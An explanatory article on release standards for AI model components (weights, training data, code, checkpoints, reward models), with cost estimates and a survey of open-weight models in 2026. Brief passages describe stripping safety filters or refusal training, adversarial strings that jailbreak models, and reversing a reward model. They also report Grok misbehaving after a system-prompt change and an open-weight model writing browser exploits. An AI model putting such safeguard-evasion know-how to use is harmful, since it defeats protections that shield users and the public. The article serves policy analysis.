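# Release standards for the separate components of AI models: weights, training data and code

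## What a model release contains and why component standards were proposed

Release standards for AI models are rules or guidelines about which parts of a model its developer may publish, which it should share only with selected people, and which it should keep private. They are needed because a developer can publish some parts of a model without the others. These parts are the weights (a large file of numbers produced by training), the data and code used to train the model, the code that runs it, and some documentation. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, November 2023) proposed that developers, standards bodies and open-source communities work out together when each component should be made public, based on the risks of each combination. This was the fourth of five recommendations in the paper, many of whose authors were at the Centre for the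 Governance of AI, a research institute.

### How training turns data into weights

A very small program can show all the components. In February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy presented *microgpt*, 200 lines of plain Python that train and run a GPT, the type of language model behind most chatbots. He wrote that larger systems add only efficiency.

The training data is a list of 32,000 names. The architecture, the design that determines how the weights are combined and applied to an input, is a much smaller relative of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. It has 4,192 weights, according to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of Karpathy's guide. The weights start out random. The training code takes one name at a time and has the model assign a probability to each of 27 possible next symbols (26 letters and a marker that separates names). It compares those probabilities with the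 symbol that came next, calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have improved the prediction, and moves each weight a little in that direction. It does this 1,000 times.

Progress is usually measured by the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct symbol. microgpt starts with a loss of about 3.3, or ln 27, which is the result of spreading probability evenly over 27 symbols. It finishes near 2.37, equivalent to choosing among roughly 11 equally likely symbols. Nobody wrote spelling rules into the program, so whatever it has learned about how names look is in the 4,192 numbers.

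Inference code loads the finished weights into the architecture and draws one letter after another until it has a new name. Someone who has the weights, the architecture and some inference code can generate names without seeing the original list or running the training code. Inference code is the easiest part to replace. Seger and colleagues point out that other developers can write their own, or have a chatbot write it, and that it need not match the original.

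Someone who wanted Welsh names could fine-tune the model, which means taking the finished weights and running the training code a little longer on a short Welsh list. A 2023 executive order required the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to report on open weights. The NTIA found that customising a model in such ways typically takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training a new one, and it expected the gap to widen. Seger and colleagues put the necessary expertise at about the level of a graduate course in machine learning, though they add that practical experience helps when training runs go wrong.

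Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use, and they vary widely in strength. To keep microgpt from printing rude words, Karpathy could add a line of inference code that checks each output against a list, or he could train the model further until it rarely produced such words. Anyone with the file could delete the line or fine-tune the model to undo the training. Users of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights, could also remove its safety filter by deleting one line, according to Seger and colleagues. Reversing trained-in behaviour takes more work because it requires a suitable dataset and some computing power.

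### Three kinds of release

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is a hosted service. Users send text through a website or an API, which lets other software call the model, and receive text back, but they never receive the weights. The operator can therefore watch for misuse, change its filters quickly and close accounts.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was also available at first only through an API. When Willison tried it on 23 October (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), Moonshot had promised to release the full weights by 4 November. It did, making Kimi K3.1 Pro an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights. The download page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, includes a few lines of code for loading the model and a licence specific to it. A model can be called open-weight even if its training data and training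 code are not released.

Being able to download a model also doesn't mean being able to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, around 670 million times as many as microgpt. They take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. A single machine with consumer graphics cards can't run a model that large, as 问舟 (2026) pointed out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, on a Chinese technology news site. A company, a university or a well-funded criminal group can still rent the hardware.

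The research institute Ai2 goes furthest. Its *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) announced five small language models together with their training data, training code and evaluation results. The release also includes 1,707 checkpoints, copies of the weights saved partway through training, so that researchers can see when a capability first appears or restart a run from the middle. A year earlier, Ai2 had similarly opened up a larger family of models with *Olmo 3*, whose users can trace the models back to their training data.

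Even a complete release leaves out the computing power. Training the smallest Olmicro model (275 million weights) takes about a day on one machine with eight high-end Nvidia processors, and training the largest (2.7 billion) takes about a week on 16 such machines. The largest has ten times the weights but needs roughly 110 times the machine time, mostly because it is also trained on about twelve times as much text. It is still a thousandth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training the leading models of 2023 at $10–100 million and cited projections of $1–10 billion in the years ahead. Publishing the weights of such a model spares recipients that expense, which they would have to pay again if they had only the code and data.

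Developers have applied the term "open-source" to many kinds of releases other than closed services, including some with restrictive licences. The Open Source AI Definition is a later attempt to settle the term's meaning. Seger and colleagues call a model open-source if at least its architecture and weights are public. They disregard licences because, they argue, a licence will not deter someone planning serious harm.

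### The 2023 recommendation

In their view, "open or closed" is a false dichotomy because many bundles of components lie between the two extremes. The benefits and risks of a release depend on exactly which components and documents it includes. A blanket ban on openly releasing a worrying model would also block a dataset or evaluation suite that might have been harmless and useful, while blanket permission would allow whatever combination of components makes the model easy to misuse.

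Seger and colleagues want fine-grained standards that prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities and protect open-source practice and its benefits wherever that is safe. Meeting both aims first requires research into how far access to each component, and each combination of components, allows people to use, reproduce and modify a model without restriction. They start this work with a table of components, but say that the full job is much larger than they could manage and that members of open-source communities should be central to it.

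The paper recommends that standard-setting organisations or industry bodies write the standards, with input from technical experts, open-source communities, policymakers and civil society. None of the candidates it considered in 2023 was an obvious fit. The US standards agency NIST and the international bodies ISO and IEC had published AI standards but did not seem to have addressed the release of foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had expertise, but its members had generally not opened their most advanced models. The hope was that a standard would make industry practice more consistent and might prepare the ground for regulation. The paper expresses doubt that all developers would comply voluntarily, so its fifth recommendation asks governments to enforce safety measures where the stakes are high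 enough.

All this assumes that nobody can take a publication back. Seger and colleagues write that there is no "undo" function. If a serious flaw turns up after release, the developer can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and a person who wants to exploit the flaw has reason to keep the old one. Developers can lose control of a model even without a public release. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved case by case, and within about a week someone had leaked them onto the internet. NTIA concluded that deliberate releases cannot be taken back either, because a platform such as Hugging Face can take a file down, but people who already have it can share it in other ways.

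The premise is strong, though it applies better to copies of a model than to its use. NTIA notes that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects whether legal tools such as takedown requests can work. Use of a 1.4-terabyte model that needs rented hardware is therefore easier to suppress than use of one that fits on a laptop. But this only slows use, and it does nothing about an actor with its own hardware. The main reason for the proposal still holds, because a developer can publish a withheld component later but cannot take back a published one.

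### The case for openness

Many people in the field presume the opposite, that components should be public unless someone shows a good reason to withhold them. They argue partly that outsiders cannot properly inspect components they cannot access. Closed models have hindered even routine research. Seger and colleagues cite a research team that wanted to measure the effect of a training method by comparing two OpenAI models, but gave up because it could not tell whether the two shared a base model.

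Supporters also defend open weights on grounds of competition and independence. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that open-weight models are often cheaper than closed ones, and that companies and researchers like being able to modify them and keep confidential data on their own systems. Supporters argue that restrictions hand control to a few large firms. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI defended the release of Stable Diffusion as an alternative to "a centralized, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger and colleagues themselves concede that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors, and that regulation risks capture by industry.

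They are less convinced that openness disperses power as much as its supporters hope. Computing power, data and talent remain concentrated whatever anyone publishes, and the original developer can add outsiders' improvements to its own products. That seems right about who can train the most advanced models, but it does little to weaken the case for openness for a hospital that wants to run a model without sending patient records to a supplier.

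The central question is whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. In ordinary software, publishing the source code has tended to help defenders more, because many people look for flaws and fixes are quick to write and distribute. Seger and colleagues accept this, and they agree that openness in AI had brought substantial net benefits up to 2023. They expect the balance to shift for highly capable models, because flaws in a model take longer to study, fixes are rarely simple, and nobody can ensure that fixes reach every copy. As an example of the danger of open weights, they cite researchers who used the weights of open models to generate strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. The strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A defender of openness could reply that the closed models were already vulnerable and that open weights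 allowed well-meaning researchers to find out.

Many respondents to NTIA's request for comments wanted it to count only the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models and existing tools such as search engines. GitHub, the code-hosting company, told the agency that the evidence then available did not justify government restrictions. More recently, Hedlin has opposed a US ban on open-weight models, though he accepts that users can often strip their safeguards and that developers cannot recall the models. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and he argues that a ban would leave the rest of the world to use those. He would prefer the United States to build safer ones.

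### Open-weight models in late 2026

In 2023 much of this dispute was about future models. Seger and colleagues judged that the models of the day arguably did not pose the most extreme risks, and advised people to prepare for the next generation. Open-weight models have since become very strong. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an index that puts models from different years on one scale, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model available to the public. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that a closed model first reached Kimi's score only 64 days before Kimi's weights were released. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release.

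The lag is not new. By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it appeared in 2024, and several other flagship releases since then were two to six months behind. However, the capabilities of a model a few months behind the best have changed.

Other measurements show a somewhat wider gap. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a mid-2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, reports a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, which suggests that public scores overstate how well open models perform. Kimi K3.1 Pro's standing also depends on the test. At its launch it beat Claude Fable 5.1 on one general index, as Willison reported, but it came 13th overall in a ranking based on more than 17,500 real work sessions, according to 问舟.

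The consequences are easiest to see in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in this area, according to Hedlin. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described a test of GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, on security fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The operator of a hosted model could at least try to detect and block such work, but there is no operator to do so when someone runs GLM 5.3 on their own machines.

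## What each component lets its holder do

Seger and colleagues end their paper with an inventory that defines each part that goes into an AI model and explains what access to it allows people to do. The table below condenses those explanations. The inventory doesn't list benefits or risks, so the last two columns are inferences from what each part makes possible.

| Component | What it enables alone | What it needs to become useful | Main benefit | Main risk |
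|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Nothing | Architecture, inference code, hardware | Anyone can run, study and adapt the model | Misuse that no operator can see or stop |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Nothing | Same as trained weights | Research on how capabilities develop | Usable copies from before safety training |
| Hyperparameters (settings for the model and its training) | Knowledge of which settings work | Training code, data, computing power | No need to repeat a costly search | Better models for the same money, whoever trains them |
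| Data-processing code | Insight into how the developer prepared the data | Raw data | Others can check and reuse the method | Faster preparation of data for a harmful model |
| Training code | Insight into the design and training method | Data, computing power | Replication and correction of results | Reproduction of a model the developer withheld |
| Inference code | Insight into running the model efficiently | Weights, architecture | Cheaper and easier use | Small, since others can write their own |
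| Safety code | Insight into how the developer tries to prevent misuse | The service or inference code it protects | Outside testing of filters | A guide to evading them |
| Training data | Insight into what the model learned from | Architecture, training code, computing power | Audits for bias and errors | Exposure of private or illegal material |
| Evaluation data and metrics | Insight into how the developer measured performance | A model to test | Independent checks of the developer's claims | Inflated scores if others train on the test |
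| Related models (such as one that scores outputs during training) | Little | The main model or its training process | Insight into how several models work together | Less work for someone building a similar system |
| Tacit knowledge | More efficient training by skilled people | Data, computing power | Wider spread of expertise | More capable models in careless or hostile hands |

Someone who has microgpt's 4,192 weights but not its architecture has a meaningless list of numbers. With the architecture, which is ordinary code, they can run or fine-tune the model using very little compute. No other component becomes so much more useful with such an easy addition, which helps explain why arguments about release are mostly about weights.

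Anyone who receives the final list of a model's hyperparameters can skip the search for settings that work. The list may fit on one page, and it includes the number of layers in the model and various settings of the training process. Developers usually test a setting by training a model with it. Grid search, the simplest search method, tries every combination, so four candidate values for each of five settings would take 4⁵ = 1,024 training runs.

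Checkpoints can come from different points within one training stage or from the ends of different stages. *PIPer* (2025), a paper on a model that sets up software environments, comes with three public models: one trained only with supervised fine-tuning (imitating examples), one trained only with reinforcement learning (trial and error with scores), and the final version. Other researchers can compare them to see what each stage contributed. Releasing checkpoints from different stages could be a problem for a more dangerous model. If its developer trained it to refuse harmful requests in the last stage, a checkpoint from the stage before would have most of its capabilities without the refusal training. A release standard for weights therefore needs to specify which checkpoints it covers.

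Tacit knowledge is the only component that nobody can upload or attach a licence to, so companies control it through employment contracts. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) cites a report that some senior researchers at Google DeepMind must take a year of paid leave when they quit.

### Three purposes

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the components of an AI model into three groups by what people want them for. The first is access to the model itself, including the weights and any ability to query, adapt or examine it. The second helps people analyse risks. It contains the training and fine-tuning data, records of how and why the developer collected that data, information about the workers who rated the model's outputs, and evaluation results. The third helps people replicate the model. It contains the technical paper, the training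 code, configuration settings, and measurements from the training run, such as the loss.

Solaiman placed each component according to its most straightforward use, but many have more than one. Training data is in the second group because researchers can search it for biases or personal information, but it is also needed to replicate the model. An auditor can also look for sources of bias in the replication materials. Intermediate checkpoints would fit in all three groups because a person can run one, use it to study how a harmful behaviour developed, or resume training from it.

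Training data is useful for both risk analysis and replication, so a standard could not simply require developers to publish everything useful for the first and withhold everything useful for the second. It would also have to distinguish between forms of access. For example, a developer can let researchers search a dataset, or give them statistics about it, without letting them download it.

The usual reasons for secrecy also differ between groups. Developers may withhold risk-analysis components over intellectual property, consent or privacy, and replication components over competition, intellectual property or misuse. Solaiman considered replication components especially easy to misuse because people can repurpose them. But the risk depends heavily on the model, because few people could afford to use a leading model's training code, while almost anyone could use microgpt's.

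### From published to usable

In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argued that knowing that a component has been published is not enough to judge its effects, because people also need to be able to use it. They distinguished resources (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and skills) and utility (for instance, whether a model works well in a given language). They then listed benefits and risks for each component.

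Hardware is the most obvious obstacle to using a model's weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs twelve Nvidia H100 processors to run at its original precision and full input length. These cost about $300,000 at the paper's prices, excluding servers and electricity. Fine-tuning all of its weights takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, or about 41 H100s, though cheaper methods exist that sometimes reduce performance. By the same arithmetic, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need 18 H100s just to hold its weights in compressed form. The 2023 inventory's phrase "very low computing costs" is therefore true only relative to training from scratch.

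People who can pay to run a model, or who choose a small one, get privacy for sensitive data and a version that does not change without notice. The privacy also protects criminals. The cost discourages some attackers and shuts out some academics.

A closed model with a free chat window may be easier for unskilled people, including attackers, to use than an open-weight model. Solaiman and colleagues note that people have consulted popular chat interfaces for help with terrorist attacks. Withholding the weights therefore does not by itself prevent misuse.

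Outsiders mostly can't run published training and inference code if it depends on software libraries that exist only inside the company that released it. This prevents scientists from reproducing the work and also hinders malicious users. Poorly written or outdated code hinders both groups too, but less.

Training data is often easier to store than people expect. The Pile, a public text collection used in many later datasets and models, including Meta's LLaMA, takes up 1,346 gigabytes. Studying such collections can help explain a model's performance and safety. However, they may contain copyrighted, private or illegal material, and publishing them can harm the people whose information they contain.

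Documentation has a similar problem to code, because the details that let a scientist reproduce a result also let others reproduce the component. Licences change what people are permitted to do with a component, but not their technical ability to do it. A permissive licence gives users legal security. A customised licence can set different terms for different models, as Alibaba did when it put tighter terms on the larger models in its Qwen2 family. However, ordinary users may struggle to understand a customised licence, and developers may struggle to enforce it.

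In most of these cases the same property creates both the benefit and the risk. Solaiman and colleagues do not estimate the size of either, so their lists alone cannot determine whether to release a component. The lists are more useful as a guide to what a standards body should measure, such as hardware cost, the skill a user needs, and whether the code runs outside the company that wrote it.

### A separate level of openness for each component

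Solaiman's 2023 paper is better known for its single scale, which has six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open. The scale is a convenient way to describe how people access a model, but it covers little about the other components. For example, two models can both be downloadable even if only one comes with its training code. Solaiman acknowledged that the scale could not fully capture such details.

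Nobel and colleagues, two law professors and an electrical engineer, give each component its own scale. They count eight components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (standing instructions that a service adds to what the user types), operational controls and records, the application around the model, and the people who build it. Several of these are not files, but the authors include them because a closed component can limit the usefulness of an open one, as when only a few companies own the hardware that can run an open-weight model.

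They also surveyed ten leading models. Four of them show how the approach works:

| Model | Training data | Training code | Type of training hardware | Weights | Usage logs and performance records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 2.5 | Private | Private | Disclosed | Private | Private |
| Alibaba Qwen3 | Private | Private | Private | Public, permissive licence | Private |
| Meta Llama 4 | Private | Private | Disclosed | Public, restrictive licence | Private |
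| Nvidia Nemotron-4 340B | Partly public | Public | Disclosed | Public, permissive licence | Private |

In the matrix, Qwen3 has the more permissive licence and Llama 4 comes with more information about hardware, so which model is more open depends on what the reader cares about. A company that wants to build a product would probably choose Qwen3, while a researcher who wants to estimate the cost of training would learn more from Llama 4. A single scale would have to rank one model above the other or score them equally.

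The survey's seven columns would allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations even if each had only two levels, but the ten models fall into just six. Weights and inference code were either both public or both private in every case, training data and training code were entirely private for every model except Nvidia's, and no developer published usage logs. The small number of combinations partly reflects the choice of models, since the survey leaves out fully open families such as Ai2's and *Instella* (2025), a family of models with 3 billion weights that comes with its datasets, full training process and optimisation details. Still, for the best-known models, you can infer most of what else is public from whether the weights are.

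The survey also has no columns for three of the components the paper itself identifies: system prompts, applications and the people who build the system. It therefore lists Claude 4 as private throughout, although Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts.

*Unbundling AI Openness*, an earlier draft by the same authors, was inspired by telecommunications. Regulators had made telephone companies "unbundle" their networks by letting competitors use particular parts, such as local lines, on fair terms. The analogy explains why it can make sense to open one part of a system and not another. It fails in one important respect, because a telephone company still controls the line a competitor rents, whereas a developer cannot control a downloaded file.

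The draft then described five typical configurations, from "fully open" to "fully closed", which look much like a single scale again. That may be unavoidable, since a buyer or a regulator often wants one label. The Model Openness Framework, another component-based scheme, also ends in a ranking. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* describes one more attempt to judge data, code, weights and documentation separately instead of classing a whole model as open or closed.

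### Components that have grown in importance since 2023

When the 2023 inventory was made, developers mostly trained language models to predict text and then adjusted them with human ratings. Since then, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers has become a major part of training. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training code makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This process uses several components that were minor or missing in 2023.

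Reasoning traces are the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, and they can also be used to train other models. According to Nobel and colleagues, OpenAI told developers in 2025 that it did not expose the raw traces of its reasoning models. DeepSeek released R1 with public weights the same year, so anyone who runs the model can read its traces. The terms explicitly allow distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. DeepSeek's own distilled versions include one with 8 billion weights that runs on a personal computer. A developer that withholds its weights but shows full traces may therefore be giving away part of what it meant to protect.

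Reward models score a model's outputs during training. A person who has one can use it to train a different model, or reverse the scores to train a model towards whatever the original developer wanted to discourage. The inventory mentions reward models only indirectly, under related models and reward functions. It says that related models are hard to use on their own, which seems too dismissive of reward models. Where a short program can check the answer, that program can do the scoring without a separate model. The inventory counts such a reward function as part of the training code, which DeepSeek kept private when it published R1's weights.

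Reinforcement-learning environments, which the inventory does not list, supply the tasks and usually the scoring. *RLVE* (2025) introduced a public collection of 400 environments, each of which generates problems, checks the answers with an algorithm and adjusts the difficulty to suit the model. The adjustment is important because a model learns little from problems it always solves or never solves. Training on all 400 raised the average score of a strong small model (1.5 billion weights) by 3.37 percentage points across six reasoning tests. Continuing the model's original training raised it by only 0.49 points, with more than three times the computing power. This is only one result on one small model, but it suggests that a good set of environments can improve a model more than a lot of extra computing.

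Synthetic-data pipelines do have an entry, as code that produces extra data resembling the original. They can now supply the whole training set for a given stage. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a pipeline that creates environments automatically and turns each into questions paired with programs that verify the answers. The paper started with an open-weight Qwen model with 7 billion weights and trained it using a published reinforcement-learning recipe. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), a study of how to choose training tasks, came with all its code, synthetic datasets and trained checkpoints. Because the data is artificial, it contains no personal information, which removes one of the main objections to publishing training data. The paper restricts the release to research use, but the accompanying MIT licence has no such restriction.

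Agent software connects a model to tools, files and other services, manages its memory and lets it carry out multi-step tasks. Nobel and colleagues treat it as part of the application layer and point out that it can make two systems with identical weights behave very differently. Adding safeguards there is often cheaper for developers than retraining the model. Nobel and colleagues cite Open WebUI, whose code was on GitHub in January 2026, as an application that people can inspect, modify and host themselves. Some providers instead keep the whole application private and offer only a chat window or an API.

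System prompts can be just as influential. In July 2025, xAI changed Grok's system prompt so that the chatbot would not avoid politically incorrect claims, and within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI and Anthropic publish their system prompts, while OpenAI and Google keep theirs private. Publication lets outsiders link changes in a model's behaviour to changes in its instructions. It also lets attackers see which instructions they need to get around, although anyone who runs an open-weight model can write a new prompt.

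### Are weights the only component that matters?

When NTIA asked for public comments on open models in early 2024, it focused on models with widely available weights. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) objected to this framing. Its 23 signatories, who came from universities, AI companies and civil society, wrote in a personal capacity. They called the idea that weights are the "fulcrum" for judging a model's effects on society "not universally applicable". They argued that the way a company develops or deploys a model sometimes matters far more, and that in other cases the government should also consider whether training data, fine-tuning data and code are public. They worried that the term "model weights" hides the other processes and data that shape how a model is used.

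Their most concrete support is a list of what outside evaluators may need for a deeper assessment. It includes checkpoints, logs of user interactions, training data, fine-tuning data and code, design parameters, evaluation results and details of the tools a model can use. An evaluator with only the weights would lack most of these. The group also argued that control over weights would not determine who holds power in the industry, because computing power, data and expertise matter too.

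The letter is less persuasive on misuse. It gives no example of data or code that would be seriously dangerous without a trained model. The risks of openness it describes are mainly that developers cannot monitor a released model or revoke access to it, and both result from releasing weights. The letter is also not independent of the other work described here. Solaiman, Bommasani and two other signatories later wrote *Beyond Release*, and another signatory co-authored the 2023 proposal.

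Which components a standard should focus on depends on its purpose. Weights deserve most of the attention if the aim is to keep people from misusing an existing model, because whoever has them can discard the system prompt and the filters. If the standard is meant to let outsiders check a developer's claims, or to limit who can build the next model, data, training code, checkpoints and environments matter at least as much. A standard that covered only weights would leave out environments like RLVE's, which anyone with a suitable open-weight model could use to make that model more capable.

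## How released components combine into capabilities

Environments like RLVE's are useful only to someone who has a model to train in them. Similarly, what most components let people do, and so how much risk their release adds, depends on what else people can get. Seger and colleagues give the example of Meta's CICERO, which plays the board game Diplomacy by combining a language model with a strategic reasoning model. Publishing only one of the two would not have given anyone the complete system.

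### Sufficient sets

A sufficient set is a group of components that, together with what is already public, lets its holder run, modify or reproduce a model. The weights of a model with a standard architecture are a sufficient set for running it, because anyone can download the architecture and inference code for free.

| Aim | Components needed | Usually public already | Main remaining expense |
|---|---|---|---|
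| Run a model | Weights, architecture, inference code | Architecture, inference code | Hardware |
| Fine-tune it | The same, plus fine-tuning code and a small dataset | Everything except the weights and sometimes the data | A short training run |
| Merge it with another model | Both sets of weights, merging code | Merging code | Very little |
| Resume its training partway | A checkpoint, training code, the remaining data | Some training code | The rest of the training run |
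| Reproduce it from scratch | Training data or a way to rebuild it, data-processing code, architecture, training code, hyperparameters | Varies widely | The full training run |
| Imitate it | Its outputs, another model's weights, fine-tuning code | The other model and the code | Collecting outputs, a short training run |

Even when the released components are sufficient for a capability, hardware limits who can use them. The processors needed to run DeepSeek V3 cost about $256,000 on their own, according to Solaiman and colleagues.

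The set of components for reproducing a model is close to what *Puro-2B* (2026) calls an "open-recipe" release. It contains the weights, the training data or instructions for reconstructing it, the training and evaluation code, and detailed configurations. Someone who follows such a recipe should expect a model of similar ability, but not identical weights.

### What a component is worth

A set is either sufficient or not, but release decisions often turn on how much easier a component makes something. A simple notation, this reference's own, helps here. Let c(k, S) be the least cost at which someone can reach capability k with the set of components S. Adding component x is then worth

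c(k, S) − c(k, S ∪ {x}).

S includes everything already public, so it grows whenever anyone publishes anything relevant.

Contributors to Karpathy's *nanochat*, a public project for training small chatbots, compete to match the score of OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests in as little training time as possible. In early February 2026 this took 2.76 hours on a machine that rents for about $24 an hour, so a run cost about $66. In March they switched to ClimbMix, a dataset that Nvidia had published, which cut the time to 2.02 hours and the cost to about $48. With nanochat's code, ClimbMix saved about $18 per run, or 27% of the cost.

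Training data and training code are complements, because having one makes the other more valuable. The ClimbMix dataset, for example, would have been useless to someone without any training code. For someone who only wants GPT-2's abilities, data and finished weights are substitutes, because having one makes the other less valuable. That person would have had no use for ClimbMix, since OpenAI published GPT-2's weights years ago.

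### A worked example

Few developers publish enough to calculate these costs for a larger model. Ai2 did for Olmo 3.1 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. It first trained Olmo 3 Think in about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, then continued the last stage of training for 21 days on 224 H100s. At Ai2's price of $2 per processor-hour, the two steps cost $2.75 million and $0.23 million.

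Let k be the level of Olmo 3.1 Think. The table covers only computing costs. In every row but the first two, the architecture and inference code are assumed to be public.

| Starting point | Cost of reaching k | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None of Olmo's components | About $24 million | Assumed: the final run is 12.3% of all research computing |
| A published recipe, without data or code | About $6 million | Assumed: experiments and rebuilding cost as much as the final run |
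| Data and code | $2.98 million | Ai2's training times and price |
| Data, code and the base model's weights | $0.67 million | The same, for the later stages only |
| Data, code and the weights of Olmo 3 Think | $0.23 million | The same, for the final 21 days |
| Weights of Olmo 3.1 Think | About $2 an hour | One rented H100 |

The first figure is based on *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which estimates the share of research computing budgets that three companies spent on the final training of released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI and, at two Chinese companies, 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax). The example uses the middle value, and the other two would give $31 million and $13 million. All three are crude guides to Olmo, because these budgets also paid for basic research and for models that the companies never released. The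 $6 million figure is little more than a guess.

The last row follows from the size of the weights file. At two bytes each, 32 billion weights take up 64 gigabytes, and running the model needs about 20% more memory, or 77 gigabytes in total. That just fits on an H100, which has 80 gigabytes, though long inputs would need more.

If Ai2 had published the data and code first, that release would have been worth about $21 million on these figures, and the weights would then have added $3 million. If Ai2 had published the weights first, they would have been worth the full $24 million, and the data and code would have added nothing. The total is the same either way, but each component's share depends on the order of release. An estimate of how much risk the release of weights adds therefore has to specify which components are already public.

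The answer also depends on k. Someone who wants a stronger model than Olmo 3.1 Think may gain more from the data and code than from the weights. Ai2 worked out its recipe on models with 7 billion weights or fewer and then quickly applied it to the larger model, so the recipe, unlike the weights, carries over to other sizes.

Publishing even a single training setting can save other developers money. To choose the learning rate for the first stage of post-training (the training that turns a base model into an assistant or reasoner), Ai2 tried four values at once, each on 256 processors for 36 hours, at a cost of about $18,000 per value. Publishing the best value saves anyone who repeats the work about $55,000, the cost of the other three runs, but saves nothing for people who only download the resulting model.

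Training a model from the released data and code also takes time. Ai2's training took 77 days, while the weights can be used as soon as they are downloaded. If Ai2 had withheld only the weights, the $3 million cost of training would have stopped most individuals and small groups, but not a company or a government.

### How well others have replaced withheld components

OpenAI published neither the weights nor the training method of o1, its first reasoning model. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), several other companies still produced reasoning models within months, some of them with several times less training computation. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many. The report also describes how a small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold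 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months.

In both cases, learning that something was possible seems to have made up for part of what the developer withheld, though it is harder to say how much. If followers could skip most of the leaders' experiments, they should spend a larger share of their computing on final training runs. MiniMax did and Z.ai did not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Both followers still spent far more on other research than on final runs, which suggests that the $6 million in the table may be too low.

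A research institute using a full set of public components can get close to the performance of a strong open-weight model whose developer kept its data private. Ai2's Olmo 3.1 Think scored 80.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 80.8% for Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, although Ai2 trained its model on about a sixth as many tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Olmo scored well below Qwen on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, at 57.5% compared with 67.3%.

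But Olmo's data depended partly on other models. It included synthetic examples with long reasoning traces, and Epoch AI notes that the process involved distillation. $2.98 million was enough to reach Olmo's performance partly because other developers had already paid for the models behind some of the data. A dataset can therefore transfer capability from one model to another even if nobody shares any weights.

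Reproduction is much cheaper for small models. *Puro-2B* reports training a counterpart to Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B on consumer graphics cards for less than $5,090.

### Why outputs can replace weights

The microgpt program shows why distillation works without the stronger model's weights. Someone who had never seen Karpathy's list or weights could ask a hosted copy for 32,000 invented names and train a new model on them. The new model would learn most of the same spelling patterns, because the invented names follow the probabilities that the weights produce. It would miss rare patterns that didn't appear in those names.

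A large model's answers also reflect the human ratings, reward models and practice tasks that its developer used in training. A person who collects the answers gets some of the benefit of all these components without having any of them.

Distillation can require relatively little text. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples, 600,000 of them reasoning problems, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that these examples contain around 4 billion tokens. The Llama 3 models were trained on 15.6 trillion, nearly 4,000 times as many. The comparison somewhat understates the training behind the distilled models, because DeepSeek started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which had already undergone their own expensive training.

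How much capability a distilled model retains depends on its size and on the task. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, while its distilled versions scored 72.6% with 32 billion weights, 55.5% with 7 billion and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. On MATH, an easier test, even the smallest version scored 83.9%, compared with R1's 97.3%.

Epoch estimates that, overall, distillation can make training several times cheaper for a broad range of abilities, but doubts that this closes a tenfold gap in computing power. Distilled models may do better on familiar tests than in general use, the strongest developers can keep their best models to themselves, and good reasoning across many settings usually also takes large-scale trial and error by the student model.

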